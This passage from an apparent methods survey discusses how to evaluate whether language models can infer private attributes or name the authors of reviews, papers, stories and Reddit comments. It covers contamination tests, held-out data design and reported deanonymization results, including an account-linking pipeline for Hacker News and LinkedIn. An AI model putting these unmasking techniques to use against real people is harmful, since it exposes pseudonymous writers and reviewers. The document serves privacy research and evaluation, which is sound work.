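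On a dataset like PersonalReddit, this method would find copies of the comments, but not a separate thread in which the user names a city. A researcher could also search for the username, but this could miss posts from the user's other accounts and posts in which neighbours mention them by name. Comparing accuracy on "clean" and "contaminated" users would also be risky, because people whose comments appear often in the training data may post more and so give a model more clues to reason from.

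The search is impossible for closed models. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detection methods in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* They also found that none of the developers of the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed their training data. Desai and colleagues report that the training data of frontier models remain inaccessible in 2026.

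### Tests based on probability

Researchers who don't have the training data can fall back on membership-inference methods such as Min-K% Prob, which treat a high probability for a text as a sign that the model trained on it. But a model also assigns a high probability to simple or conventional text that it didn't train on. Fu and colleagues tested assumptions of this kind on data that developers had used for pretraining, and found that the methods could do about as badly as random guessing.

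*Hubble* indicates roughly how often a text must appear in the training data for these methods to detect it. A common measure of their success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For template biographies in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best of four methods reached 0.57 with one copy, 0.69 with four, 0.90 with 16 and 1.0 with 64. A Reddit comment that appears once in the training data is thus close to undetectable with these methods, even when the test avoids the date differences that distort some membership benchmarks.

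The tests are also harder to apply to chat models, because they need token probabilities, which a provider may not reveal. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, also notes that training on human feedback can erase the probability signals that older tests rely on.

A weak signal in each text may become detectable when researchers combine many texts. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) evaluated three methods that test whole datasets. They used 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct.

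LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect texts with a reference set that the model is known not to have seen. It combines several probability measures to test whether the suspect texts look more like training data than the reference texts do. This worked fairly well when the two sets were alike. However, it wrongly reported that OLMo 2, an open model with documented training data, had been trained on parts of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, probably because the suspect parts differed from the reference parts in difficulty or style.

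Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a second model to write the reference set, so a real one isn't needed. When that model learned from 2,000 documents per dataset, its imitation was so poor that a classifier could tell real from generated text without using the model under test, and only 12 of 32 results were correct. When it learned from almost the full datasets, 23 of 32 were correct.

The third method, CoDeC, shows the model another example from the same dataset and measures whether this makes the test item more probable. The example usually helps if the dataset is unfamiliar to the model, but adds little if it is familiar. In a test on four web-text collections, CoDeC flagged both the training and held-out parts. It can detect that a kind of text is familiar to the model, but cannot reliably determine whether the model was trained on a particular selection of it.

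PersonalReddit would be difficult for all three. A fair reference set would need Reddit comments from the same years and forums that no developer could have collected, but the dataset came from a public archive. Newer comments would differ in topic and slang. Generated comments would have to imitate hundreds of people in 381 forums. CoDeC might only detect that the model is familiar with Reddit.

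*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes another test, which Oren and colleagues developed for published benchmarks. If a model assigns a higher probability to the test items in their published order than in a shuffled order, it has probably trained on the file. The test makes few statistical assumptions, but it detects only training on the file as a whole. It therefore doesn't suit PersonalReddit, which never existed as a public file. Any of its comments in the training data would have been scraped from individual pages.

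Even a reliable positive result would not show whether the exposure had changed the model's answers. Braun cites Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorising a test item and exploiting it. A model can store an item and still answer as it would have without the exposure. In a privacy evaluation, for example, a model may remember a user's comment about a recipe without that helping it guess the user's income.

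### Probing internal activations

Memorisation may leave traces inside a model that do not appear in its output. Researchers can look for them by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If the probe can separate suspect texts from unseen ones, the model may be representing the suspect texts as familiar. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders could not have used it on GPT-4.

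A probe will also pick up any other difference between the two sets. Braun therefore requires that someone who sees only the texts be unable to tell which set a text came from. He tested his method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose creators had inserted some questions from a common-sense benchmark into the training data 7 or 50 times. They had chosen the questions at random, so the remaining questions made an ideal comparison.

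The probe found no reliable difference at either number of copies. One of four comparisons at first looked significant, with a *p*-value of 0.0075. But when Braun accounted for the uncertainty in his correction for differences between the texts, the *p*-value rose to 0.0745 and he no longer counted the result as a detection. An earlier probe by Liu and colleagues had done little better on models from the same source, with AUCs of 0.54 for one copy and 0.52 for two.

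According to Braun, the model in his experiment had demonstrably memorised the questions, but the probe did not detect this. He regards a null result as weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of what went into the training data are still the most reliable evidence, with statistical tests as a supplement. Braun recommends that makers of new benchmarks keep a random portion of the items off the web, so that later testers have a matching set for comparison. This would not have worked for PersonalReddit, because the comments had been public for years before anyone selected them.

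## Collecting texts and labels the model cannot have seen

Unlike Staab and colleagues, someone planning a new evaluation can start from texts that no developer could have used for training. These are either private texts, such as peer reviews that a conference never published, or texts that people published after the developer released the model. The procedure is much the same for both:

1. Choose texts whose labels the researchers can verify.
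2. For published texts, set a date line and find out when each text first appeared.
3. Obtain the writers' consent or the approval of an ethics board.
4. Strip names and other direct identifiers from the texts, and keep the labels away from the model's provider.
5. Use only providers that agree not to train on what they receive.
6. Switch off web search and other tools, and record everything the model receives, including anything the software adds.
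7. Retire the texts for any model that could have trained on them.

Desai and colleagues used both designs in a December 2026 study. They collected 18,677 texts from six sources and asked models to name each writer.

### Private texts

The largest source is the 15,136 reviews that 3,342 reviewers wrote for ICML 2020. Few researchers could have obtained them. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study, had been a program co-chair of the conference, and the University of Maryland's institutional review board, which vets research on people, approved the analysis. Daumé ran all the experiments on this source himself and never shared the reviews with his co-authors. The published results are aggregates and include no reviewer names or passages from reviews.

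The other private source is much smaller. Four of the study's authors and two doctoral students volunteered 398 reviews they had written between 2015 and 2026 for 26 conferences and workshops. Consent was simple, but six people from neighbouring research fields are a poor sample of writers in general. Two of the six wrote all 132 meta-reviews in the set, which are short reports that sum up other people's reviews.

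Some of the 398 volunteered reviews may have been in a model's training data even though they were collected as private texts. Authors normally receive the reviews of their submissions and may quote them online, and 19 of the volunteered reviews are on a public website without the reviewer's name. The link between each review and its writer stayed private, so a model trained on one of these reviews would still have had to infer who wrote it, unless the reviewer had revealed this somewhere.

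The main drawback of private data is that other researchers can't check the result. They can't obtain the ICML reviews to rerun the test or look for mistakes in the labels, so they have to trust the one person who handled the data.

### New texts

The four recent sources consist of texts posted online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5:

- 1,559 signed peer reviews from 47 journals that publish their reviews, including 90 from the Nature family
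- 120 papers on language processing, uploaded to a preprint server between 19 and 22 October
- 206 stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors, mostly from the websites of literary magazines
- 1,258 Reddit comments from 32 subreddits, each with at least 200 words of the user's own text

Anyone can collect such texts, and the labels are easy to verify because the byline or username is on the same page. But a crawler that copies the page captures both the text and the label, so the protection depends entirely on the page being newer than the model's training data.

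### New texts can have old labels

In author identification, the label for a new text is also new, because nobody could have recorded who wrote the text before it existed. But in attribute inference, the label can be much older than the text, as with the Melbourne commuter's city.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the writers for the labels privately and checking whether each fact is already public. They could also look for facts that changed after the model's release. Suppose the commuter has just moved to Hobart and complains about the traffic there. A model that relies on old posts will answer Melbourne, and a model that uses the clues in the new comment will answer Hobart. Researchers would probably struggle to find enough such people for a large test. Those people also must not have announced their new home online before the release.

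A model can also guess correctly about something it has not seen. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) tests how well models can reproduce medical findings. The researchers gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions of 2,131 papers published after the model's cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet where a paper had found an effect, the model correctly predicted its direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. The researchers therefore ran every task in their final benchmark twice, once with access to data and once without. Without the data, models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks.

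A privacy evaluation could use the same control by asking for the subject's sex, age or city without showing the text. The score would measure how well a model does by guessing common answers. It would not show whether the model remembers the subject from its training data, because without the text the model cannot tell whom the question is about.

### Release date or knowledge cutoff

Texts and labels should date from after the model's release, although many researchers use its knowledge cutoff as the dividing line. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee to testers that the model has seen nothing newer. Data from later training stages, such as users' preferences between answers, can carry newer information. Some developers don't publish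 a cutoff.

Their example is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It normally denied knowing about later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month, which had become public only on 8 November. The researchers acknowledge that this is only suggestive, because press reports in October had discussed a possible visit and the model could have guessed the date.

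Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models' knowledge of events from different periods. Grok-4's knowledge held up until late 2024, matching the November 2024 cutoff stated by its developer, xAI. When asked, the model gave November 2023.

The release date is safer because most providers don't change the weights of a named version after releasing it. For open-weight models this is certain, since people have their own copies of the weights. If the weights haven't changed, the model can't have been trained on a text that first appeared after its release. The release date also works when the cutoff is unknown. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which lacked a cutoff for some models, tested models released in July and September 2024 on papers from 2025.

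The system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's text, can give a model information from after its training cutoff because the provider can update it at any time. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt of Anthropic's chat app mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Such details will seldom matter for a test on private individuals.

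The stricter rule takes more time and leaves less data. Opus 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, so waiting for its release meant giving up nearly three months of texts. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff as a compromise. They add that developers have been releasing models sooner after their cutoffs, so this may be equivalent to using the release date.

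A single dividing date also has to fall after the training cutoff of every model compared. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses 1 May 2026 for nine models, but three of them have cutoffs in June. Only 56 of the puzzles in its evaluation set are newer than that date, and a drop in accuracy on them could also mean that recent puzzles are harder. *Puzzling-Bench* calls the comparison a useful check rather than a decisive test.

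Li and colleagues used only papers published between July and September 2026, after the latest cutoff among their eight models. They concede that cutoffs cannot rule out exposure in later stages of training, and one of the models, Opus 5.5, was released on 22 September, after most of that period had passed.

The date of the text needs as much care as the date of the model. Li and colleagues dated each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere and dropped 95 candidates that had already been online as preprints. They also found databases that filled in 1 January when the real date was missing. In a privacy evaluation, a short story reprinted in a magazine or a comment copied from an older thread would also seem newer than it is.

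### The rule applied to the study itself

Desai and colleagues state that only texts published after a model's release are completely safe from contamination. Their own recent texts fully meet this standard for only one of the models they tested.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Recent texts older than the release |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | none |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 8% |
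| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | all |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | all |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the older texts are all stories or journal reviews, so their results on papers and Reddit comments are also uncontaminated. Claude Fable 5.2 is the difficult case because it produced the study's most striking numbers and Anthropic released it about ten days after the researchers finished collecting. Whether its results on recent texts are uncontaminated depends on the accuracy of its stated cutoff of June 2026.

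Contamination is still unlikely. The oldest of the recent texts was less than seven weeks old when Fable 5.2 came out, so Anthropic would have had to gather these pages and train on them at the very end of development. Fable 5.2's result on the ICML reviews doesn't depend on dates.

The best evidence that a model can name the writer of a text it has never seen is therefore Opus 5.5's result on the Reddit comments, where it named the writer of 17%. It is less certain how much better Fable 5.2 is at this. Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by 14 percentage points on the Reddit comments but by only 7 on the ICML reviews. Training exposure to the Reddit comments could in principle explain some of the larger gap, though the two sources differ in many other ways.

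### What the model and its provider receive

Before sending a text to a model, the researchers removed direct clues to the writer's identity. They stripped the private reviews of the reviewer's name, the submission number, the scores, and the reviewed paper's title and authors. They left out Reddit comments that contained the username, a link to a personal page, or a sensitive disclosure.

They kept references to the writer's own publications, which are a strong clue. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 journal reviews that cite the reviewer's own work, and for 17% of the others. Someone trying to unmask a reviewer would also see these citations, so it makes sense to keep them when estimating the overall risk. To measure how well a model recognises writing, researchers would have to remove the citations or report the two groups separately.

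The researchers sent the providers only the texts, not the key linking the ICML reviews to their writers, and scored the answers on their own computers. They reached most models through paid APIs whose terms rule out training on the requests or the answers. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which several companies host, they used only hosts that keep no data. Outsiders can't verify that a provider honours such terms.

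Web search has to be off because a single query could bring up a review with its byline. Some evaluations need search, as AgentDoxx did for its strongest set-ups, but limiting the results by date gives only weak protection. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to January to September 2024 and still got a page, with a listed publication date of 14 January, about the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

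The answer can also leak through the software that connects the researcher to the model. In an early run, Desai and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool for programmers. When the model correctly attributed a text to the account holder, it quoted that person's email address. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues confirm in *user awareness in frontier models* that the tool adds the logged-in account's email address to the model's context, the text it receives with each request. Folder names and saved notes can reveal the user in the same way.

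This would have been especially damaging for the 398 volunteered reviews, since some of the reviewers were also running the study. The researchers switched to APIs, except in a few side experiments where knowing the account holder was unlikely to help. They noticed the problem only because the address appeared in the model's explanation. A model could use such a clue without mentioning it, so testers need to record the complete request.

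The access route affected the scores in another way. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the API. In a separate comparison on 500 comments with the email address removed, it named the right user 181 times through the API and 145 times through Claude Code. A low score can therefore mean that the model declined to answer, and the same model may offer less protection when reached by another route.

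### Results

The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person. It leaves out texts for which the model gave no valid answer.

| Source (number of texts) | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5 | 48.8 | not tested | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Volunteered reviews (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
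| Journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Papers (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.9 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did better on the private reviews than on the stories and Reddit comments. Desai and colleagues cite this as evidence against contamination, since the private labels were never online. The comparison is suggestive, but the reviewers are machine-learning researchers, who publish a great deal under their own names, and accuracy rises with a model's familiarity with the writer.

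The scoring rules differ between sources. For papers, naming any co-author counts, which is easier than naming a single writer. For the ICML reviews, the researchers accepted abbreviated first names and missing or extra middle names. A strict rule would mark "J. Smith" as an error even though it might be enough to expose the reviewer. Under strict matching, Fable 5.2's score falls from 55.5% to 50.2%. The researchers checked the additional matches and found few errors, so the lenient figure is probably more accurate.

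Real attackers may also have information that the test withholds. ICML published a list of its 2020 reviewers, without saying who had reviewed which paper. When the researchers added the 3,672 names on this list to the prompt for 2,000 of the reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Reviewers could opt out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84.1%, and the model chose correctly for about nine in ten of the reviews whose writer was listed. If a conference publishes such a list, attackers could identify more of its reviewers than the score without the list suggests.

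These percentages count texts, so they don't directly measure the privacy risk to each person. The most active Reddit users contributed more comments and were easier to name, which raises the Reddit figure. When each user is weighted equally, Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit falls from 31% to 24%. It named 26% of the 860 users at least once. It also named all six writers of the volunteered reviews at least once, but six people are too few to tell us much about anyone else.

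An average also doesn't show how much an attacker could rely on a particular answer. Fable 5.2 gave a quarter of its answers on the recent texts a confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. Someone who acted only on the confident answers would seldom accuse the wrong person.

### Texts that an AI wrote

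People now write many texts with AI, which makes recent texts a problem in a way that the ICML reviews of 2020 are not. The researchers checked the texts with Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector. It labelled 770 of the 1,559 journal reviews and 30 of the 120 papers as AI-written, but only 15 stories, 28 Reddit comments and 2 of the volunteered reviews.

Models named the person who signed an AI-written journal review only 1% to 4% of the time. Excluding these reviews raises Fable 5.2's accuracy on journal reviews from 21.4% to 39.3% and Opus 5.5's from 15.2% to 28.4%. On papers, Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 46.2% to 57.3%.

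The lower score estimates how often a model can name the writer of a journal review, given how people write reviews today. The higher score applies better to reviewers who write their own, though it still includes texts that the detector labelled as mixed. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 45% of the fully human journal reviews and 24% of the mixed ones.

Removing texts this way makes the result depend on the detector. In another part of the study, Pangram 4.1 labeled none of 9,687 human texts as AI-written, so it probably removed few human-written ones here. It missed about 3% of fully AI-written texts in that part, and any that remain among the journal reviews would lower the score slightly.

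### Keeping the texts out of later models

A test set that is clean today can leak into the next model's training data. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) proposed three strategies to prevent this for language benchmarks in general. They assumed that developers don't want to cheat, but that any text a crawler or provider can reach will end up in training data. People who build privacy datasets can follow only some of this advice.

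One strategy is to encrypt the test file before uploading it, under a licence that forbids sharing altered versions. The key can be public, because the aim is only to stop crawlers from reading the text. This works for data about invented people but is unsuitable for data about real ones, since anyone could use the key to read their private details. Desai and colleagues released neither their private data nor the models' guesses about who wrote each text.

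Evaluators can also refuse to test a model unless its provider offers a way to keep the test data out of training. This strategy suits privacy datasets best, because it protects the people in the data as well as the test. In 2023 it ruled out many systems. OpenAI had offered such a guarantee only since March of that year, for some API requests but not for ChatGPT, and Google's Bard offered none. The paid APIs that Desai and colleagues used in 2026 meet the condition, at least according to their stated terms.

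Finally, Jacovi and colleagues advise against using data that appears online together with its solution. They also recommend publishing the web page around each test item, so that others can check whether it reveals the answer. The private reviews follow the first recommendation, but the signed journal reviews violate it by design, which is acceptable only while they are newer than the model. Researchers running a test on pseudonymous users cannot publish the surrounding pages, because that would reveal who the users are. They can still examine the pages, discard items whose label appears there, and report how many they removed.

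Any set of public texts eventually becomes unsuitable for testing new models, whatever precautions testers take. A model released in 2027 may well have been trained on the journal reviews and Reddit comments of October 2026, including the names, so testers will need to collect new texts. This is easier if the collection procedure is automatic. Li and colleagues can rerun theirs on newer papers, and *Puzzling-Bench* gains new puzzles with each quarterly release of its source data.

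Private texts can remain usable as test data for longer, provided that nobody publishes the labels and the providers keep to their terms. If a provider does train on a test set, the contamination can spread to other models trained on its model's output. Jacovi and colleagues therefore treat those models as contaminated too. They advise anyone who accidentally sends test data to an unprotected service to announce it, tell the dataset's creators, and replace the exposed items if possible. In a privacy evaluation, the people whose texts leaked should also be told.

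## What a model already knows about the author of a new text

Holding out a text does not keep its author's other writing out of the training data. Desai and colleagues tested models on reviews that had never been public and on comments newer than some of the models. But many of the writers had been publishing for years, and the models had probably trained on some of their earlier work.

### Text, label, person and community

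A test design can keep four things out of a model's training data. For the Melbourne commuter who complains about a hook turn, they are:

- the text: the complaint itself
- the label: the commuter's city or, in author identification, the username that belongs to the complaint
- the person: everything else by or about the commuter, such as years of old posts
- the community: what other people write in the same places, such as a forum for Melbourne drivers

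Private reviews and comments published after a model's training data was collected give evaluators text the model has not trained on. In author identification, the model also has not seen the label, which is the link between that text and its author. It may still have trained on other text by or about the author, or on text from the author's community.

Whether researchers should hold out the person depends on the task. Attribute inference needs no record of the subject, so researchers can test it on people absent from the training data. Author identification requires some knowledge of the writer, so its score would fall to about zero for such people. That score therefore depends on which writers are in the sample, however carefully the researchers chose the texts.

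Knowledge of the author's community is harder to exclude, and often there is no reason to exclude it. A model can infer Melbourne from a mention of a hook turn only if it has learned about the city's traffic from what people have written. But knowing a community can also give a model a shortlist of possible authors, and models seem to know some communities much better than others. Claude Fable 5.2 named the user behind 79% of the comments in r/cpp, a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected more text from programming forums because it improves a model's coding. The users sampled from the two forums may also have posted different amounts.

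### Activity and readership

Outsiders can't search the training data of these models, so Desai and colleagues used stand-ins for how much of a writer's work a model had probably seen. For Reddit, they counted each account's posts and comments in the same subreddit between June 2025 and May 2026. For fiction, they added up the ratings of each author's books on the book review site Goodreads.

| Activity or readership | Texts | Fable 5.2 correct | Opus 5.5 correct |
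|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit: no posts | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| Reddit: 1–50 posts | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| Reddit: 51–200 posts | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| Reddit: 201–500 posts | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| Reddit: over 500 posts | 165 | 69% | 36% |
| Fiction: no Goodreads profile | 71 | 4% | 0% |
| Fiction: under 100 ratings | 39 | 18% | 3% |
| Fiction: 100–999 ratings | 34 | 24% | 9% |
| Fiction: 1,000–10,000 ratings | 28 | 50% | 21% |
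| Fiction: over 10,000 ratings | 34 | 100% | 91% |

The overall Reddit score of 31% for Fable 5.2 is an average over very different groups. It would have been much higher if the researchers had sampled only regulars, and close to zero if they had sampled only newcomers. The 2% in the top row comes from a single comment, and its writer may not have been new to Reddit, because the count leaves out other subreddits and earlier years.

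The volunteered reviews show the same pattern on a small scale. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 66% of the 174 ordinary reviews by the two most senior reviewers and 23% of the 92 reviews by the other four. Gemini 4 Argon named the writer of 71% and 14%, respectively.

### Asking the model

Desai and colleagues also tried a more direct measure. They gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They averaged the answers from two separate requests. The prompt did not include the test text, so the model could not base its rating on how recognisable the text was.

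On ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it had rated 0 and correctly named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3. The table shows the results for two other models, split at an average rating of 1.5. A paper's rating is that of its best-known co-author.

| Source | Opus 5.5, rating below 1.5 | Opus 5.5, rating 1.5 or more | Gemini 4 Argon, rating below 1.5 | Gemini 4 Argon, rating 1.5 or more |
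|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stories | 0.7% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 54.3% |
| Papers | 17.6% | 37.6% | 14.3% | 35.4% |
| Nature-family reviews | 37.5% | 61.8% | 29.4% | 74.0% |
| Other journal reviews | 2.5% | 29.4% | 4.4% | 38.6% |
| Reddit comments | 4.2% | 43.6% | 6.0% | 65.9% |

The low-rated groups for papers and Nature-family reviews contain only 16 to 21 texts each, so their percentages are rough. The contrast is strong in the larger groups.

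On Reddit, the rating was a better predictor than posting activity of which accounts Opus 5.5 identified, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.78 (0.5 is chance). The rating was also predictive among accounts with similar activity, where Opus 5.5 identified between 17% and 56% of those it had rated at least 1.5 and at most 14% of the others.

For the ICML reviewers, the researchers counted how often each reviewer's name appeared near the name of a major machine-learning conference in Dolma, a public training corpus of about 2.6 trillion tokens. This count correlated at 0.31 with the share of the reviewer's reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly. The correlation was weaker for the number of papers a reviewer had published (0.13) and for citations (0.11). A correlation of 0.31 is modest, but it may understate how much exposure matters, because Dolma is not the corpus that Anthropic used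 and people with common names get inflated counts.

### What the rating can and cannot show

The model itself reports the familiarity rating, which can be too low or too high. Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the writers of 126 Reddit comments, and 70 of these came from accounts it had rated below 1.5. A username can hardly be deduced from a comment, so the model must have stored something about most of those accounts. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a person is absent from the training data. Opus 5.5 also rated 219 accounts as familiar but failed to identify them from their comments.

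Opus 5.5's ratings also predict Gemini 4 Argon's successes, so they don't just reflect a quirk of one model. Argon named the writers of 52.9% of stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 had rated at least 1.5, and 0.8% of the rest. The ratings must track something the two models have in common, most plausibly how much the author has published or how often other people mention them.

All of this evidence is correlational, because the researchers could not vary how much of a writer's work a model had trained on. Prominent writers differ from obscure ones in other ways, perhaps by having a more distinctive style or referring more often to their own projects. A model could also guess the best-known regular in a subreddit and be right whenever that person wrote the comment. Such guessing can't explain most of the successes, since the sample averages about 27 users per subreddit, but it may contribute.

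Another experiment gives more direct evidence that models store profiles of individual users. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, each with a subreddit, and had it write two comments in the style of each account. They then asked it, in the usual way, who had written each imitation.

| Group of accounts | Accounts | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---:|---:|
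| Rated familiar, identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Rated familiar, not identified | 219 | 4% |
| Not rated familiar, identified | 31 | 16% |
| Not rated familiar, not identified | 149 | 0% |

The prompt contained no real comments by the user, so whatever made the imitations recognisable came from the model's weights. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so it could have relied on the same mistaken profile of a user both times. But that would probably not produce such a large gap between familiar users it had identified from real comments and familiar users it had not. For at least some people, the model's stored profile apparently resembles how they really write.

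A new comment by one of these users is therefore not a clean test of attribute inference, because the model's stored profile of the user may include their home city.

### Topic or writing?

A model can connect a text to a known person by its style or its subject. Someone who knows a field well can often guess who wrote a paper from its title. To test how well a model can do this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language processing that the Pangram detector had labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each paper, asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher, and counted the answer correct if either was a co-author.

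| Information given | Question | Co-author named |
|---|---|---:|
| Five topic keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

In the two topic conditions, the prompt stated that the question was not who had written the paper. The keyword result suggests that broad knowledge of the field accounts for only a small part of the model's success. But the title and abstract were enough for about 18 of the 34 papers, and the full text added only about eight more.

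The step from 53% to 76% does not isolate the effect of writing style. The abstract is already a sample of the authors' writing, the full text adds much more content, including citations of their earlier work, and the question also changed. The experiment shows that a narrow description of a new paper can reveal nearly as much about its authors as the paper itself, because researchers tend to continue what they have already published.

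Peer reviews gave a very different result. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer correctly for 2.0% of 789 journal reviews when given the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and for 28.4% when given the review itself. Many people are qualified to review any given paper, so its topic does little to identify the reviewer. The review contains much better clues, not all of them stylistic. In one correct identification, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", along with British spelling and a specialist's reading of an economic paradox.

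Self-citations are another clue to who wrote a text. Fable 5.2's accuracy was far higher on the few journal reviews that cite the reviewer's own work, and the other models show similar gaps. Gemini 4 Argon named the reviewer for 76.4% of reviews with a self-citation and 12.5% of those without. Excluding texts that the detector labelled as AI-written raised its accuracy on reviews without self-citations to 24.6%, so the model could often name the reviewer without this clue. The gap was smaller for papers, where self-citation is routine. Fable 5.2 scored 72.2% on papers with self-citations and 41.6% on those without.

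These comparisons probably overstate the effect of the citation alone, since people with many publications have more work to cite and are better known to the model. It is also somewhat unclear what text the models received, because Desai and colleagues report that 82 of the 106 self-citing journal reviews gave the reviewer's name in the citation, but also that they removed every occurrence of the name before testing.

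To test how much style matters, the researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to disguise its author while preserving the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy then fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on the volunteered reviews and from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers. Wording therefore seems to matter a good deal for reviews and very little for papers. Some of the drop may not be due to style, because a rewrite can also blur telling details.

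Rewriting stories protected well-known authors less. Opus 5.5 had rated the author as very familiar for 34 stories. It named the author for 32 of these when given the original stories, and for an average of 27.5 when given the rewritten versions.

### Linking accounts instead of naming authors

The same problem arises in research on linking accounts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell that two profiles belong to one person. Lermen explains in a blog post of the same title that nobody can check a guess about a truly anonymous person. The researchers therefore either used people who had linked their own accounts or split one account into two.

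Their main test connected LinkedIn, the professional network, with Hacker News, a technology forum. They collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had posted the link in their Hacker News biographies, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News side. The model then had to find the matching account among about 89,000. The procedure had four steps:

1. A model summarised what each user had revealed on each site.
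2. A search by similarity of meaning picked the 100 Hacker News summaries closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A cheap model, Grok 4.1 Fast, chose the best candidate or declined to choose.
4. A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, compared the two profiles and stated how confident it was that they matched.

The researchers could set the precision, which is the share of accepted matches that are right, by accepting only answers above a certain confidence. At 99% precision, the procedure correctly matched 45.1% of the users. A method that compares lists of attributes without a language model, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, matched 0.1%.

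Two further tests split Reddit accounts. The first separated what 9,781 users wrote in r/movies from what they wrote in five smaller film forums, and used only their opinions of films. The second separated 5,000 users' older comments from their newer ones, with a year's gap between them, and hid the newer halves among 10,000 candidates. At 99% precision, the researchers matched 2.8% of the users in the first test and about a third in the second.

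They also gave an agent with web search the edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users. It correctly named 226 of them and was wrong about 25. Because the agent could look people up, this result is weak evidence about what the model already knew.

None of these tests holds out the text, the label, the person or the community. The Hacker News biographies had publicly displayed the correct answer, and Reddit shows the same username next to both halves of a split account. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most developers train on Hacker News and Reddit but not on LinkedIn. Even if they are right, a model could have learned the connection from Hacker News alone.

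### The argument from reasoning effort

Lermen and colleagues address this concern with an argument about reasoning. Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, often with an adjustable level of effort. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 at low and high effort and compared the share of users it matched correctly.

| Test | Precision | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
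| Hacker News and LinkedIn | 90% | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | 98% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | 99% | 36.0% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 90% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Reddit film forums | 99% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Higher effort helped in the film test and, at strict precision, in the LinkedIn test. Lermen and colleagues see this as some evidence that reasoning plays a significant role and that memorisation alone cannot explain the results. They add that memorisation would not reduce the threat to privacy.

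The argument wrongly assumes that extra reasoning does not help a language model remember. The assumption sounds plausible because a person who doesn't know a phone number can't deduce it.

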